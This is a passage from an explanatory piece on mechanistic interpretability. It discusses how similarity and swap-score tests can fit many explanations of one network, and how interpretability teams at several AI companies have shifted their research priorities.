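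Looking inside the networks can distinguish some of these mechanisms. On Sun and Toneva's measure, different sorting algorithms scored 0.43 on average compared with each other, while sorting and counting algorithms scored 0.01. But Sun and Toneva warn that although a network's internal states must match an algorithm if the network uses it, a match doesn't prove that the network does.

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, found that many different explanations of the same network can have perfect swap scores. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute whether exactly one of two bits is 1, which is parity for strings of length two. The network contained 85 smaller circuits that each did the task perfectly, and each circuit had about 536 consistent interpretations as logic gates. When the researchers instead started from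 two candidate algorithms, they found 159 ways to match one or the other to the network with perfect swap scores, including at least one for each algorithm.

The number of explanations grew quickly with the size of the network, but fell when the network had to learn up to four tasks at once. A language model is very large and does many tasks, so it isn't obvious which effect would be stronger. The design for OLMo reduces the problem of multiple explanations by fixing the dimensions on half of the snippet pairs and testing several answers after each swap, but can't eliminate it. If two explanations pass every test, the next step is to find an intervention for which they predict different results.

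Méloux and colleagues note that one could also stop requiring a unique explanation and ask only that an explanation predict the model's behaviour or help control it. By that standard, a partial automaton that covers only two punctuation rules can be worth having, but only if it does something a simpler tool can't. A parser already finds unclosed brackets in code that a model has written, so the automaton would have to predict, before the model writes anything, which prompts will cause the error.

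Some large companies have moved their interpretability research in this practical direction. In December 2026, Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* described how Anthropic's team had shifted from trying to understand networks fully to doing work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had announced a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

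Some researchers still pursue fuller accounts. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an informal essay from the company Goodfire, Cammarata argues that researchers can now understand most individual neurons, even in models with trillions of parameters. If so, finding the right activity to swap would be easier, but researchers would still have to show that this activity changes from symbol to symbol as the automaton's table predicts.
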